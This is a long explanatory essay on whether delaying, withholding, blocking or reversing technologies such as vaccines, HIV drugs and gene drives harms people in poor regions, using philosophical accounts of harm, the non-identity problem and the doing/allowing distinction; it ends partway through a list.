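# Is it a harm to slow or reverse technological development in poor regions?

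## What it means to pause technology in poor regions

A pause in technology is any deliberate step that makes a technology arrive later, spread more slowly or go out of use. Governments, companies, donors and campaigners take such steps for reasons including safety, profit and the protection of nature. Some of these steps affect people too poor to get the technology any other way. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the steps harm these people and about who, if anyone, has wronged them.

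In the simplest case, one official decides whether a cheap vaccine against a disease that kills children will reach a poor region this year or in five years, and picks the later date. Children whom the vaccine would have saved die in the meantime. Some people say that the official has killed them, while others say that the official has only failed to help them, which may be callous but is different from killing.

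Both positions have defenders. When commentators in *Nature* and *Science* urged scientists to stop or avoid gene editing in human embryos, Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues (2015) replied in *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos* that whoever intentionally refrains from life-saving research is "morally responsible for the foreseeable, avoidable deaths of those who could have benefitted". The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson (2003), in *We Don’t Owe Them a Thing!*, accepts that people owe compensation for the evils they inflict, however far away the victims live. But he denies that anyone has a general duty to make others better off, and so denies that it is generally our fault when they are not, though he allows that sympathy may still move us to give.

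Malaria vaccination is a real case close to the invented one. The World Health Organization cleared two malaria vaccines for international purchase, RTS,S in 2022 and the cheaper R21 in 2023. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, estimated that under existing plans it would take another decade for all children in malarial countries to have access to one. Malaria kills about 130,000 children a year in Nigeria alone, and they estimated that the vaccine could save at least 40,000 of them. But no single official there chose the later date. Nigeria's health budget was about $10 a person, while even R21 cost more than $15 a child. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, rationed doses for a time, and the routine programme covered only new infants. The example of the invented official leaves out these constraints, which makes it useful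 for testing principles but rather misleading as a picture of how most delays happen.

### Five kinds of pause

People can pause a technology in at least five ways, and an argument that works against one of them may fail against another.

- *Forgoing* is not developing a technology that one could develop. A halt to research on embryo editing would be a case, since the treatments it might yield do not exist yet.
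- *Withholding* is having a technology and not sharing it with people who lack it. By the 1990s antiretroviral drugs, at about $12,000 a patient each year, were keeping people with HIV alive in Europe and the United States while millions elsewhere went without, as Daily Nous' *Philosophers On Access to Medicine* recounts.
- *Blocking* is stopping someone else from supplying, financing or adopting a technology. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ended a project that was testing genetically modified mosquitoes as a step towards malaria control.
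- *Withdrawal* is taking away a technology, or the support it needs, from people who already use it. The United States did this in 2025 when it paused the foreign aid that paid for HIV treatment abroad.
- *Reversal* is a society giving up, by its own decision or its government's, a technology already in use. Country after country banned leaded petrol, the last of them in 2021.

A company that declines to sell its medicine cheaply withholds it, while a company that goes to court to stop another firm from making a cheap copy blocks it. Either can leave a clinic without drugs, but the difference matters a good deal to a libertarian like Narveson, whose position sounds the most tolerant of delay yet condemns blocking, a common form of it. *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge* (Gilabert, 2006) quotes his view that the poor suffer from "less-developed technology",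 which "full and free trade relations" can repair. On that view, nobody owes a poor region a free vaccine, but a government that forbids its sale does something seriously wrong.

The Burkinabè case raises a different question about who counts as deciding. According to Target Malaria (2025), the research consortium behind the project, two national agencies and an ethics committee had approved the release, and the villages at the field sites had agreed to it. The team released one small batch on 11 August. A week later the authorities told it to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry announced the end of all the project's work in the country. A poor country's government made this choice without orders from a rich donor or foreign campaigner, but it is much less clear whether the people most exposed to malaria had a part in making it. No one knows what they lost by the decision either,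 because these mosquitoes were an experiment and the tool they were meant to lead to might never have worked.

Withdrawal seems the plainest harm of the five, though in the American case the size of the loss depended heavily on how others responded, as it does in most pauses. The Daily Herald reported that people died waiting for medicines during the disruption. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* gives provisional figures for PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, which had 20.5 million people on treatment in 2025, against 20.6 million the year before. The number who received testing and counselling fell much further, from 84 million to 67 million. Rigby, reporting for Reuters on figures from the United Nations AIDS programme, gives 32.1 million people on treatment from all sources in December 2025. That was up 2.7% in a year, whereas the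 number had usually risen by around 4% in earlier years. Other donors and local governments had filled many of the worst gaps. However, year-end totals can hide months of interrupted treatment, and missed tests show up as illness only later.

Reversal is the kind of pause that people most readily defend, because giving up a technology can benefit the people who used it. Leaded petrol is an example. The Consilience Project's essay on the side effects of progress cites an estimate that lead poisoning from all sources caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019.

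### Pauses in one region and pauses everywhere

Some pauses apply only to poor regions, as when a donor country stops paying for a drug there that its own citizens still take. Others apply to the whole world, and poor regions bear part of the burden without being singled out.

A vote in October 2025 came close to producing a worldwide pause. Members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments and conservation groups, debated a motion that called on members not to consider releasing genetically modified wild organisms able to reproduce in natural ecosystems. The amended text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), specifically named gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. The operative wording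 did not single out Africa, but gene drives are among the tools that researchers hope to use against malarial mosquitoes, and most people who die of malaria are African children. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) records that members narrowly rejected the motion. Yacine Djibo, who runs the health advocacy group Speak Up Africa, welcomed the result in Ghanaian Times' *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress sets new course* because it kept "all potential options on the table".

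Whether a pause applies only to poor regions or to everyone affects its fairness more than the size of the loss. A donor who stops paying for other people's drugs gives up nothing the donor needs. People who agree to a worldwide pause accept it for themselves too, but it can still affect some places much more than others, as with a ban on mosquito research, which would do Switzerland almost no harm.

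### How technology reaches poor countries

Firms and laboratories in a few rich countries invent most of the technology that poor countries use, and other countries adopt it later, often much later. Economists call this spread *diffusion*. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes a familiar pattern in which a few adopters with technical skill or a taste for risk go first, most others follow once they see that the technology works, and the cautious come last. Along the way, users have to learn new skills, and somebody has to build what the technology depends on, such as roads, fuel stations and repair shops for cars. The paper estimates an average lag of 41 years between invention and adoption across 31 technologies and 139 countries.

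Medicines show the same pattern. Chinese scientists identified the malaria drug artemisinin after a search that began in the 1960s. According to the Center for Global Development, the discovery took almost a decade to leave China, and combination treatments based on it took another twenty years to become widely available where malaria was common.

A pause can therefore slow either invention or adoption. A *frontier pause* slows the growth of the world's stock of techniques, while an *adoption pause* slows the spread of existing techniques to places that do not yet use them. Forgoing is a frontier pause, while withholding and blocking mostly affect adoption. The vaccine in the opening example already exists, so its delay is an adoption pause.

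A model by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, helps to show how the effects differ. Let *q* be a poor country's level of technology as a fraction of the world frontier. The further behind a country is, the more there is to copy and the faster each unit of effort moves it forward. A country that falls back therefore speeds up, one that gets close slows down, and in the long run it grows at the same rate as the frontier, from a fixed distance behind. That distance is given by

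*q*\* = [θβπ / Γ(ρ + *g*)]^(1/ε)

where θ is the country's capacity to absorb new techniques, β the chance that a firm keeps its profits rather than losing them to corruption or seizure, π the profit on each new product, Γ the cost of adoption, ρ the rate at which people discount the future and *g* the growth rate of the frontier. The exponent ε measures how strongly backwardness speeds up copying.

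An adoption pause works like a rise in Γ. If ε is 1, a lasting barrier that doubles the cost of adoption halves the country's income relative to the frontier, even though its growth rate eventually recovers. If the barrier is removed after five years, the country returns to its old relative position. With a five-year stop to invention at the frontier, the poor country's losses come later. It still has a backlog of technology to copy, so at first it loses little and even narrows the gap. Once invention restarts, the frontier runs five years behind where it would have been, and eventually the poor country does too.

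The model tracks output, so it does not count the children who die before a country regains its old income. It also treats all technology alike. When a disease has no effective remedy, poor regions have no existing technology to adopt. Pausing the development of malaria vaccines in the 1990s, for example, would have harmed the poor far more than the rich.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes for that person. Health and lifespan are part of it, and income matters mostly for what it buys.

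Whether a pause lowers someone's welfare depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which that person's actual condition is compared. An unvaccinated child is no worse off than before the vaccine existed, but much worse off than if it had arrived this year. *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* sets out a further choice between what would otherwise have happened and what would have happened had the agent done nothing impermissible. Much public argument is implicitly about baselines. For example, Greenpeace opposed golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, and a letter from Nobel laureates, published by the campaign Support Precision Agriculture, attacked this opposition as a possible "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied, in EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates*, that the rice had "failed as a solution". If that is right, the children the rice was meant to help would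 have gone without vitamin A whatever Greenpeace did.

Gilabert defines a *negative duty* as a duty not to harm people by depriving them of access to something, and a *positive duty* as a duty to help them gain or keep that access. Emptying a clinic's fridge of vaccines breaches a negative duty, while declining to fill it breaches at most a positive one. Blocking a delivery is harder to classify, because the person who turns back the van takes away nothing the patients already have but does keep them from getting the vaccines.

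*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. *Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result, because they breach a duty or violate a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that consequentialists think doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and that almost all their opponents disagree. Neither camp has a fixed position on pauses. A consequentialist must support a pause that prevents a greater loss than it causes, and a deontologist may condemn a pause even if it does a great deal of good.

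On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, we compare the total good in each outcome, whoever enjoys it. On both views, a late vaccine is a loss for children already alive. The views can differ on a delay of fifty years, because a change that large also affects who meets whom, and so which children are born.

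### Three questions that people run together

"Delay kills" combines three separate claims: that the delay is a harm, that it is as bad as actively harming someone, and that it is wrong all things considered. A ban on leaded petrol may leave the owner of an old car worse off and still be right. Someone can also think the vaccine official's choice is indefensible while denying that it amounts to killing.

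The philosopher Warren Quinn, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a reason for keeping the second and third apart. Police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but if they break in without justification, their offence is if anything worse. In the same way, allowing a death may be easier to justify than causing one, but allowing one without justification may be just as bad.

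Savulescu and colleagues hold researchers responsible for deaths that research could have averted, but they say that bringing edited embryos to term before the technique is safe would be highly unethical. So they reject a pause on research but accept one on use.

The first question about a proposed pause is whether it leaves anybody worse off, because if it does not, there is no harm to assess. The next questions are what role the agent plays and then what the affected people can claim, since even allowing someone to die may wrong them if they had a right to help. After that, the assessment depends on evidence. Lights, in *Technology is the only thing that has ever reduced poverty*, treats the benefit to the poor as beyond dispute, but critics of growth dispute it, and the claim needs testing before anyone can estimate the harm of delay. A rough estimate is needed to weigh the objections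 from degrowth and environmental ethics, or the danger that a pause might avert, for which advanced AI is now the hardest case. The terms on which a delay could be fair come last, because they matter only if the pause is still defensible after the earlier questions.

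## Deciding whether a delay leaves anyone worse off

Suppose a child in the region was one year old when the official delayed the vaccine for five years. In the third year of the delay, the child caught the disease and died. Without the delay, the vaccine would have prevented this. Most people would say the delay left the child worse off, but it is hard to state a general rule that supports this judgment without also supporting absurd ones in other cases.

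### The counterfactual comparison

The rule that philosophers discuss most is the *counterfactual comparative account*. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version of it and states the basic idea roughly as follows:

An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person would have been better off if the event had not occurred.

The closest possible world is the way things would have gone without the event, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Here the event is the official's choice of the later date. Without it, the child would have received the vaccine on the earlier date and grown up. That life is better for the child than one that ends at three or four, so the choice harmed the child. The size of the harm is the difference between the two lives, perhaps sixty years.

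The same steps can give a different answer for another child, because no vaccine saves everyone. By the earlier estimates for Nigeria, a year without the vaccine leaves at least 40,000 children worse off in this way, while up to 90,000 others would die of malaria even with it. The delay certainly harmed some of these children, but because nobody can tell afterwards which ones, hardly any family could prove that it harmed their own child.

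### When the delay only keeps back a benefit

The most common complaint about the counterfactual account is that it counts too many acts as harms. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Hanna quotes, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin by keeping them. Bradley finds this implausible, since "[m]erely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person". The vaccine official could similarly argue that the region never had the vaccine and has only had to wait longer for a gift.

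In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), Feit accepts the verdict that Bradley finds implausible. He classes such cases as preventive harm and argues that we can explain away the intuition that nobody was harmed. He adds that harm in this sense is compatible with many views about how much harm matters morally. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) disputes this last point, arguing that his defence fails to answer the charge that the account conflicts with standard views of harm's moral significance.

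Justin Klocksiem, another defender, has tried to avoid the verdict. In a 2012 paper that Hanna examines, he argued that whether we see a harm depends on how close the better outcome was. We tend to see a harm if someone had to step in to stop a benefit that was already on its way, and a mere failure to benefit if someone would have had to step in to bring it about. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem assumes that Archie was never likely to hand it over.

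Hanna tests this by changing Archie's reasons. If Archie was simply selfish, his intention was probably shaky, and Jughead might never have had the hat anyway. But suppose Archie changed his mind because a snobbish critic mocked the hat and he worried that Jughead would dislike it. Without that change of mind, Jughead would probably have got the hat, so the account implies that Archie harmed him. Hanna thinks this is the right result. If the Joker harms Robin, he does so by keeping a benefit from him, and Batman's change of mind has the same effect. Hanna compares this to stealing medicine that is on its way to a dying patient. The thief takes nothing the patient has, yet plainly harms her.

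Blocking a vaccine delivery closely resembles that theft. Hanna's argument goes further by implying that an official who cancels a delivery affects the child in the same way as the campaigner who persuaded him to cancel it.

Hanna also shows that the account counts fewer acts as harmful than its critics think. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. Without that decision, he might just have forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile, so the decision may not have left Robin worse off. Similarly, a minister in a rich country who briefly considers sending vaccines abroad and drops the idea has probably not harmed anyone on this account, while one who cuts a region from a funded schedule probably has. This result is slightly uncomfortable, because a donor who planned to share and then cancelled counts as causing harm when one who never planned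 to share anything does not. The donor who never planned to share may still have done wrong, since people may have a claim to help that nobody meant to give.

Klocksiem's later paper, *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), kept the account but separated the existence of a harm from responsibility for it. As Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) explain in *Doing Harm*, on this view Robin suffers a harm, but Batman does harm to Robin only if he is causally or morally responsible for it. Batman is neither, because he was passive and broke no obligation. For the vaccine, this would mean that the delay was bad for the child in any case, but that whether the official did the harm depends on his part in it and his duties.

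Carlson and colleagues raise three objections:

- If Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, then Batman harms Robin, just as anyone who performs a kick kicks.
- Klocksiem needs to count "negative events", such as Robin's not being happier, as harms. But then people suffer a harm whenever they miss any benefit. Someone who receives $50 suffers one by not receiving $1,000.
- Suppose Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs when he would otherwise have given him an even better one. On Klocksiem's view Batman does harm to Robin, though he would have done none by keeping both sets.

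The last objection applies only partly to medicine. On Klocksiem's view, an official who sends a good vaccine in place of a slightly better one does harm, while an official who sends nothing avoids doing harm only if he had no obligation to send any. Even if these objections defeat Klocksiem's way of separating the child's loss from the question of who is responsible for it, there is still a case for separating the two.

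The golf clubs are also a poor guide to the vaccine because so little is at stake. Hanna notes that a defender could require a harm to reach some minimum size, which would exclude the golf clubs but could not plausibly exclude a child's death. He also suspects that people call an act harmful partly because they disapprove of it, and they do not disapprove of Batman. Bradley himself points out that a falling boulder hurts its victim just as much whether or not someone pushed it.

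### When something else would have caused the same delay

In Bradley's other well-known case, which is harder to dismiss, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no overall harm. Philosophers call this the *preemption problem*.

Real delays tend to have several causes at once. Suppose the clinics in the region have no working refrigerators for the vaccine. If they would have had none for five years, the official's decision made no difference to the child. If the refrigerators would have arrived after two years, the child who died in year three would have lived, so the decision harmed that child but not one who died in year one. If they would have arrived after four years, the decision harmed only the children who died in year five. A pause therefore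 causes only the deaths that occur in the part of the delay when no other obstacle would have prevented vaccination.

That seems right for refrigerators but less so for people. Suppose two ministries each ban the vaccine, when either ban alone would have kept it from the child. Neither ministry made a difference by itself, so on the counterfactual account neither did the child overall harm, yet the child died because of what they did. Hanna replies by distinguishing overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery, for example, still harms you in one respect by cutting you open. Each ban could likewise be a pro tanto harm because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived the child of a future. This relies on the idea of plural harm, which Feit has developed in detail. *Plural harm* (2023) argues that Feit's version is fatally flawed and that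 the general strategy is unlikely to work. Even if the theory fails, we can still ask what would have happened if both ministries had lifted their bans. If the child would have lived, each ministry has a reason to try to get both bans lifted.

A single decision-maker can create a similar puzzle. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, which Hanna discusses, a furious man named Knight chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him if he had not learned restraint in anger management. The simple account implies that the choking benefits the victim. It also implies that a health minister who bans a vaccine for five years benefits the children if he would otherwise have banned it permanently.

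Hanna responds by treating free acts differently from other events. On this view, we compare the victim's condition with what it would have been in the closest possible world where the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. If the minister's most fundamental intention was to keep the vaccine out, we compare the children's condition with what it would have been without a ban, and the ban harmed them. This revision assumes, controversially, that people who act freely could have acted otherwise. It is also hard to apply to a government, where a dozen people may have backed the same ban for different reasons. It does not help with the two ministries, because Hanna keeps the original verdict where one person's act forestalls another's.

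Norcross himself concludes, more radically, that an act harms someone only relative to an appropriate alternative, and that which alternative is appropriate depends on the context of the conversation. This would explain why people can argue for years about whether a campaign against golden rice harmed anyone. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against Norcross. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a position between the two, keeping the counterfactual comparison but giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the question the situation raises.

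### Rival accounts of harm

Some philosophers think these problems show that we should not define harm by what would otherwise have happened. Their accounts give different answers about the child who died in year three.

The simplest alternative uses the person's earlier state as the baseline. The child was well before the infection and dead after it, so the disease clearly made the child worse off. But the child had no vaccine before or after the decision to delay, so the delay harmed the child only if we count it as a cause of the death. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, object to this baseline with the case of Bamm-Bamm, a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, but she has obviously harmed him. A pause that keeps a curable patient ill has the same effect. On this baseline,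 almost any pause would also count as harmless in a region whose people are getting richer, because they would be better off than last year even if the pause had halved their progress. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a newer account that still uses a historical baseline.

Seana Shiffrin rejects comparisons altogether. According to Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, she thinks of a harm as a condition that severely conflicts with a person's will, or that leaves a severe gulf between the will and the condition. A child with severe malaria is surely in such a condition, whatever would have happened otherwise. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no wills, and one might have the same worry about very young babies, who are among those a vaccine is for. A broader version counts any bad state as a harm. Rabenberg replies with a case in which a magician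 replaces your lost arm with one that aches and often falls asleep. The magician has caused you to be in a bad state, but it would be strange to say that he harmed you.

On *causal accounts*, an event harms someone if it causes that person to be in a bad state. If "bad" means bad in itself, the child's fever counts but the lost sixty years do not, and a painless death would not count as a harm. If "bad" means a state without which the person would have been better off, the lost years do count, but the account has some odd results. Johansson and Risberg imagine a hundred fans queuing to cure Batman with a pill. The first fan cures him, but the last has a pill that also tastes of strawberries and would have made him slightly happier. On their reading, the closest world in which Batman is not moderately well off is one where he got the strawberry pill. Being moderately well off therefore counts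 as a bad state, and the account implies that the fan who cured him harmed him.

Johansson and Risberg propose a simpler account: to harm people is to affect their well-being adversely. This account handles preemption easily, because a stock market crash can affect an economy adversely even if another crash would otherwise have followed. Its answer is much less clear in the golf clubs case. Batman's keeping the clubs stops Robin's life from improving but leaves him where he would have been if Batman had done nothing, and Johansson and Risberg suggest suspending judgement. The vaccine decision shares both features. Johansson and Risberg do not define "adversely affect", and they accept that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals.

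| Account | Did the delay harm the child? | What if another obstacle would have caused the same delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparison | Yes | Not overall, though the two obstacles may have harmed the child together |
| Earlier state | Only if the delay caused the death | No change |
| Shiffrin's non-comparative account | The child suffered a harm; the delay did it only if it caused the child's condition | No change |
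| Causal accounts | Yes, if the delay caused the illness, but some versions ignore the lost years | No change in the simplest version |
| Johansson and Risberg's negative influence | Unclear, as with the golf clubs | Still unclear; the other obstacle does not rule harm out |

Most of the doubt in the middle column is about whether a delay can cause a death. None of these accounts gives a reason to think the child lost nothing. The counterfactual comparison is the most useful of them for judging a pause, because it measures what the decision could change, including how many people it affected and by how much.

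Officials should still be careful how they use the counterfactual account. Johansson and Risberg show why with an example about four buttons, which can be adapted to dates. Suppose an official can deliver the vaccine now, next year, in nine years or in ten. If he did not choose next year, he would choose now, and if he did not choose nine years, he would choose ten. On the counterfactual account, choosing next year harms the children and choosing nine years does not, even though next year is obviously better for them. The remedy is to compare all the available dates with each other, not only with the one he would otherwise have picked.

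### People who would not otherwise have existed

The child in the example was already alive when the official decided. Long delays also affect people born afterwards, many of whom would not have existed without the delay.

Parfit (1984) points out in *The Non-Identity Problem* that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Big social changes affect whom people marry and when they have children. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks that one or two centuries after a community chooses a policy, nobody living in it would have been born if it had chosen a different one.

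Imagine a fifty-year pause on electrification in a poor region. A woman born there in year forty grows up without electric light or a refrigerator. Her life is hard but well worth living. Without the pause, her parents would probably never have met, or would have had other children. So the decision to start the pause did not make her or most people her age worse off, a difficulty known as the *non-identity problem*.

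Parfit's best-known version of the non-identity problem is a policy called Depletion, in which a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves its distant successors much worse off than the different people who would otherwise have existed. Unlike Depletion, a technology pause often imposes losses on people who are alive when it begins. A girl who is five when a pause on electrification starts may go without power until she is fifty-five, and she can make the ordinary complaint that the pause made her life worse.

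Some people born later can complain too. Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The glass harms the child because the child would have existed anyway. Similarly, a pause may not affect some families' lives for a while, so their next children would have been born with or without it.

A much larger group can object to later decisions, even if they have no complaint about the first one. If the government renews its pause on electrification in year forty-five, the woman born in year forty already exists, and she is worse off than if the government had lifted the pause. Most people who live under a long ban will at some point have been made worse off by a decision to keep it. This argument is weaker for a pause on invention, because lifting a research ban does not immediately supply the discoveries that decades of research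 would have produced.

Even a five-year delay can raise the problem. A child who dies at twelve months in year three was conceived after the official's decision. An earlier vaccine might have saved an older brother or changed the parents' plans, and any small change would probably have led them to conceive a different child. On a strict reading, the decision harmed the child who was already one year old at the time, but not this baby. Few people would accept that only one family has a grievance, and several philosophers have tried to explain why.

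### Replies to the non-identity problem

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compares two women. Ruth is pregnant and can take a treatment that lets her child live to eighty instead of forty. Clare is not pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will live to forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait, even though conceiving now wouldn't be worse for anyone. Parfit concludes that it makes no moral difference whether the bad effect is worse for a particular person. On this *No-Difference View*, the baby's death counts against the official as heavily as the older child's.

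Others accept that Clare has a reason to wait but think it is weaker than Ruth's reason to take the treatment. Parfit calls this a Two-Tier View. The choice can arise in health policy when a programme that tests pregnant women competes for money with one that tests women before they conceive. According to a summary in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, someone who gives priority to particular people would fund the pregnancy tests unless testing before conception was sufficiently more cost-effective. Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, points out that it is hard to know how large the moral difference is, and sometimes hard to tell which kind of choice one is facing. *Non-Identity Matters, Sometimes* (2013) also argues against Parfit, but only for some cases. Someone who takes a two-tier view of a fifty-year pause would have to discount the losses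 of later generations, and there is no agreed rate for this.

The philosopher David Boonin goes much further and holds that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He accepts that this is hard to believe of a policy whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people centuries later. In reply, Parfit proposes that it is wrong to make things go much worse when another act would have been worse for nobody, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. This principle would apply to an official who could deliver a vaccine on time without leaving anyone worse off. In practice, prompt delivery usually leaves somebody worse off in some way, and then the principle does not settle whether a delay is wrong.

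Non-comparative accounts of harm seem well suited to this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives Shiffrin's example of someone hit on the head by a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift. The victim ends up richer but has still been harmed. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that causing a child to exist with pain or disease harms the child even if the child's life is worth living. On these accounts, the woman born in year forty could say that the pause harmed her if it caused her poverty.

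Parfit raises a powerful objection by imagining a third woman, Sarah, who can only have children who will live to forty. Most people think it is permissible for her to have one. Her child would be in the same state as Clare's, so the child's state cannot explain why Clare acts wrongly. Similarly, parents in a poor region do nothing wrong by having children who will grow up poor but have good lives. If a government acts wrongly by keeping the region poor, the children's condition cannot fully explain why. Part of the reason must be that the government could have brought about a future with better-off people.

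That is an impersonal reason. Parfit stated an early version of it, which he called Q. It holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is the worse one. Q implies that the fifty-year pause would be worse than no pause, but only if the pause doesn't change the size of the population.

### The 223 million additional people

Delays can change the size of a population considerably. The Green Revolution spread high-yielding crops through poorer countries from the mid-1960s. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated that if it had begun ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010, an increase of about 4%.

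A delay would have meant less food but more people, because the new crops reduced births by more than they reduced deaths. Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields lowered infant and adult mortality and had no visible effect on net migration. With a ten-year delay, more people would have died young and many more would have been born. The 223 million is the additional births minus the additional deaths, so it doesn't measure how many people the delay would have killed. The estimate is also uncertain, because countries that grew mostly rice, wheat and maize already had faster population growth before the new crops arrived, although the estimated effect was slightly larger when the researchers adjusted for this.

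On the *total view*, whether it was good or bad that these people never existed depends on the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose the average life without the delay scores 50, on a scale where zero is the point at which life stops being worth living. The delayed world has 4% more people, so it contains more total welfare as long as its average stays above about 48. Income per person there would have been 17% lower, which may or may not bring the average down that far.

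A rough calculation suggests that the delay would reduce total welfare. It assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that each 1% rise in income adds the same amount, and that everyone has the average income, about $7,500 a year without the delay. On those assumptions, the delay reduces total welfare unless life would be worth living on less than about $60 a year. But if most of what makes life good depends little on income, the loss per person could be under 4%, and the total view would favour the delay. The result depends heavily on an assumption nobody knows how to check, about how much of what makes life good depends on income.

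The total view can favour even larger losses if the population grows enough. In the extreme case, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Some philosophers reply that it is less repugnant than it looks, or that almost every credible theory implies something similar.

On the *average view*, we compare welfare per person, so the delayed world is worse if its people are worse off on average. That seems sensible here, but the view also has the strange implication that adding a happy person to the world is bad if everyone else is even happier. *Critical-level* views are meant to avoid both problems by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. Many of the 223 million might fall below that level. But these views can imply that a future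 full of lives that are worth living but below the level is worse than one whose people would be better off not existing.

A person-affecting view does not count the additional people, because never existing would not have been worse for them. It considers only the effect on those who would have lived either way, chiefly people already alive when the delay began. They would have been poorer and some would have died sooner, so the delay is worse. This verdict is much more secure than that of the total view, but it leaves out most of the people living in 2010. A ten-year delay would have altered so many marriages and conceptions that most younger people in the delayed world would be different individuals from those who actually lived, so the 223 million are not a separate group added to an otherwise unchanged population.

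Parfit's last proposal was a wide person-affecting principle that counts being caused to exist as a benefit. Under this principle, one outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. The delayed Green Revolution might benefit people more in total, but it would very probably benefit each person less. The principle includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

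An official who defends a delay by citing additional births has to rely on the total view or something close to it, and that view applies to more than crops. If 4% more people can make up for a poorer and sicker population, a government could defend withholding contraceptives in the same way, provided the births outweighed the losses, and few people who defend a pause would want to argue for that.

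## Deciding whether the person who delays does harm or allows it

On the counterfactual comparison, the child who was one year old when the official delayed the vaccine ended up worse off, but that doesn't settle whether the official killed the child. Some accounts of harm also left open whether a delay can cause a death at all. In a broad sense, it clearly can. If you stop watering a houseplant and it dies, your neglect caused its death, and by the same reasoning the delay caused the child's. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this broad sense includes harms that people merely fail to prevent, so it cannot distinguish killing from letting die.

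Most people think doing harm is morally different from allowing it. The *doctrine of doing and allowing* is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. If the doctrine is true, whether a pause in development is justified depends a good deal on whether pausing does harm or allows it.

### Two cousins in the bath

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels tried to show that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves no better than Smith. He concludes that if killings usually seem worse, something else must explain it.

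If Rachels is right, an official who lets children die by delaying a vaccine acts as badly as one who poisons them, other things being equal. But other things are rarely equal. In Rachels's example, Jones lets his cousin drown because he wants him dead, while an official who delays a vaccine may only want to save money or avoid a scandal.

Some critics deny that Smith and Jones are equally bad. Frances Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the boy back to life. Scott Hill points out that Smith never had the option of letting the boy die. He adds a third man, who finds the boy already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die. Hill judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

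Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objects to Rachels's generalization from one pair of cases. It assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to an act's wrongness, so that a factor that makes no difference in the bath cases makes none anywhere. But factors may combine in other ways, and malice as strong as Smith's and Jones's might hide a difference that is obvious when people have ordinary motives. If one matched pair were enough to settle the matter, a pair in which killing looks much worse than letting die would also establish the opposite conclusion.

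Quinn would answer Rachels as he did in the case of the police break-in. The difference between doing harm and allowing it affects what it takes to justify an act, and neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. But people who order a pause nearly always offer one. A health ministry, for example, might hold back a malaria vaccine to pay for a tuberculosis programme that saves more children. Quinn could accept that as a reason to let some children go without the vaccine and still reject it as a reason to kill any of them.

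### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Anyone who thinks the distinction matters has to say where it lies. Philippa Foot begins with the sequence of events that leads to the harm, which in the vaccine case runs from a mosquito bite through an infection to a death. She describes four ways in which an agent can be related to such a sequence:

- *Initiating* is setting the sequence going, for example by releasing infected mosquitoes in a village.
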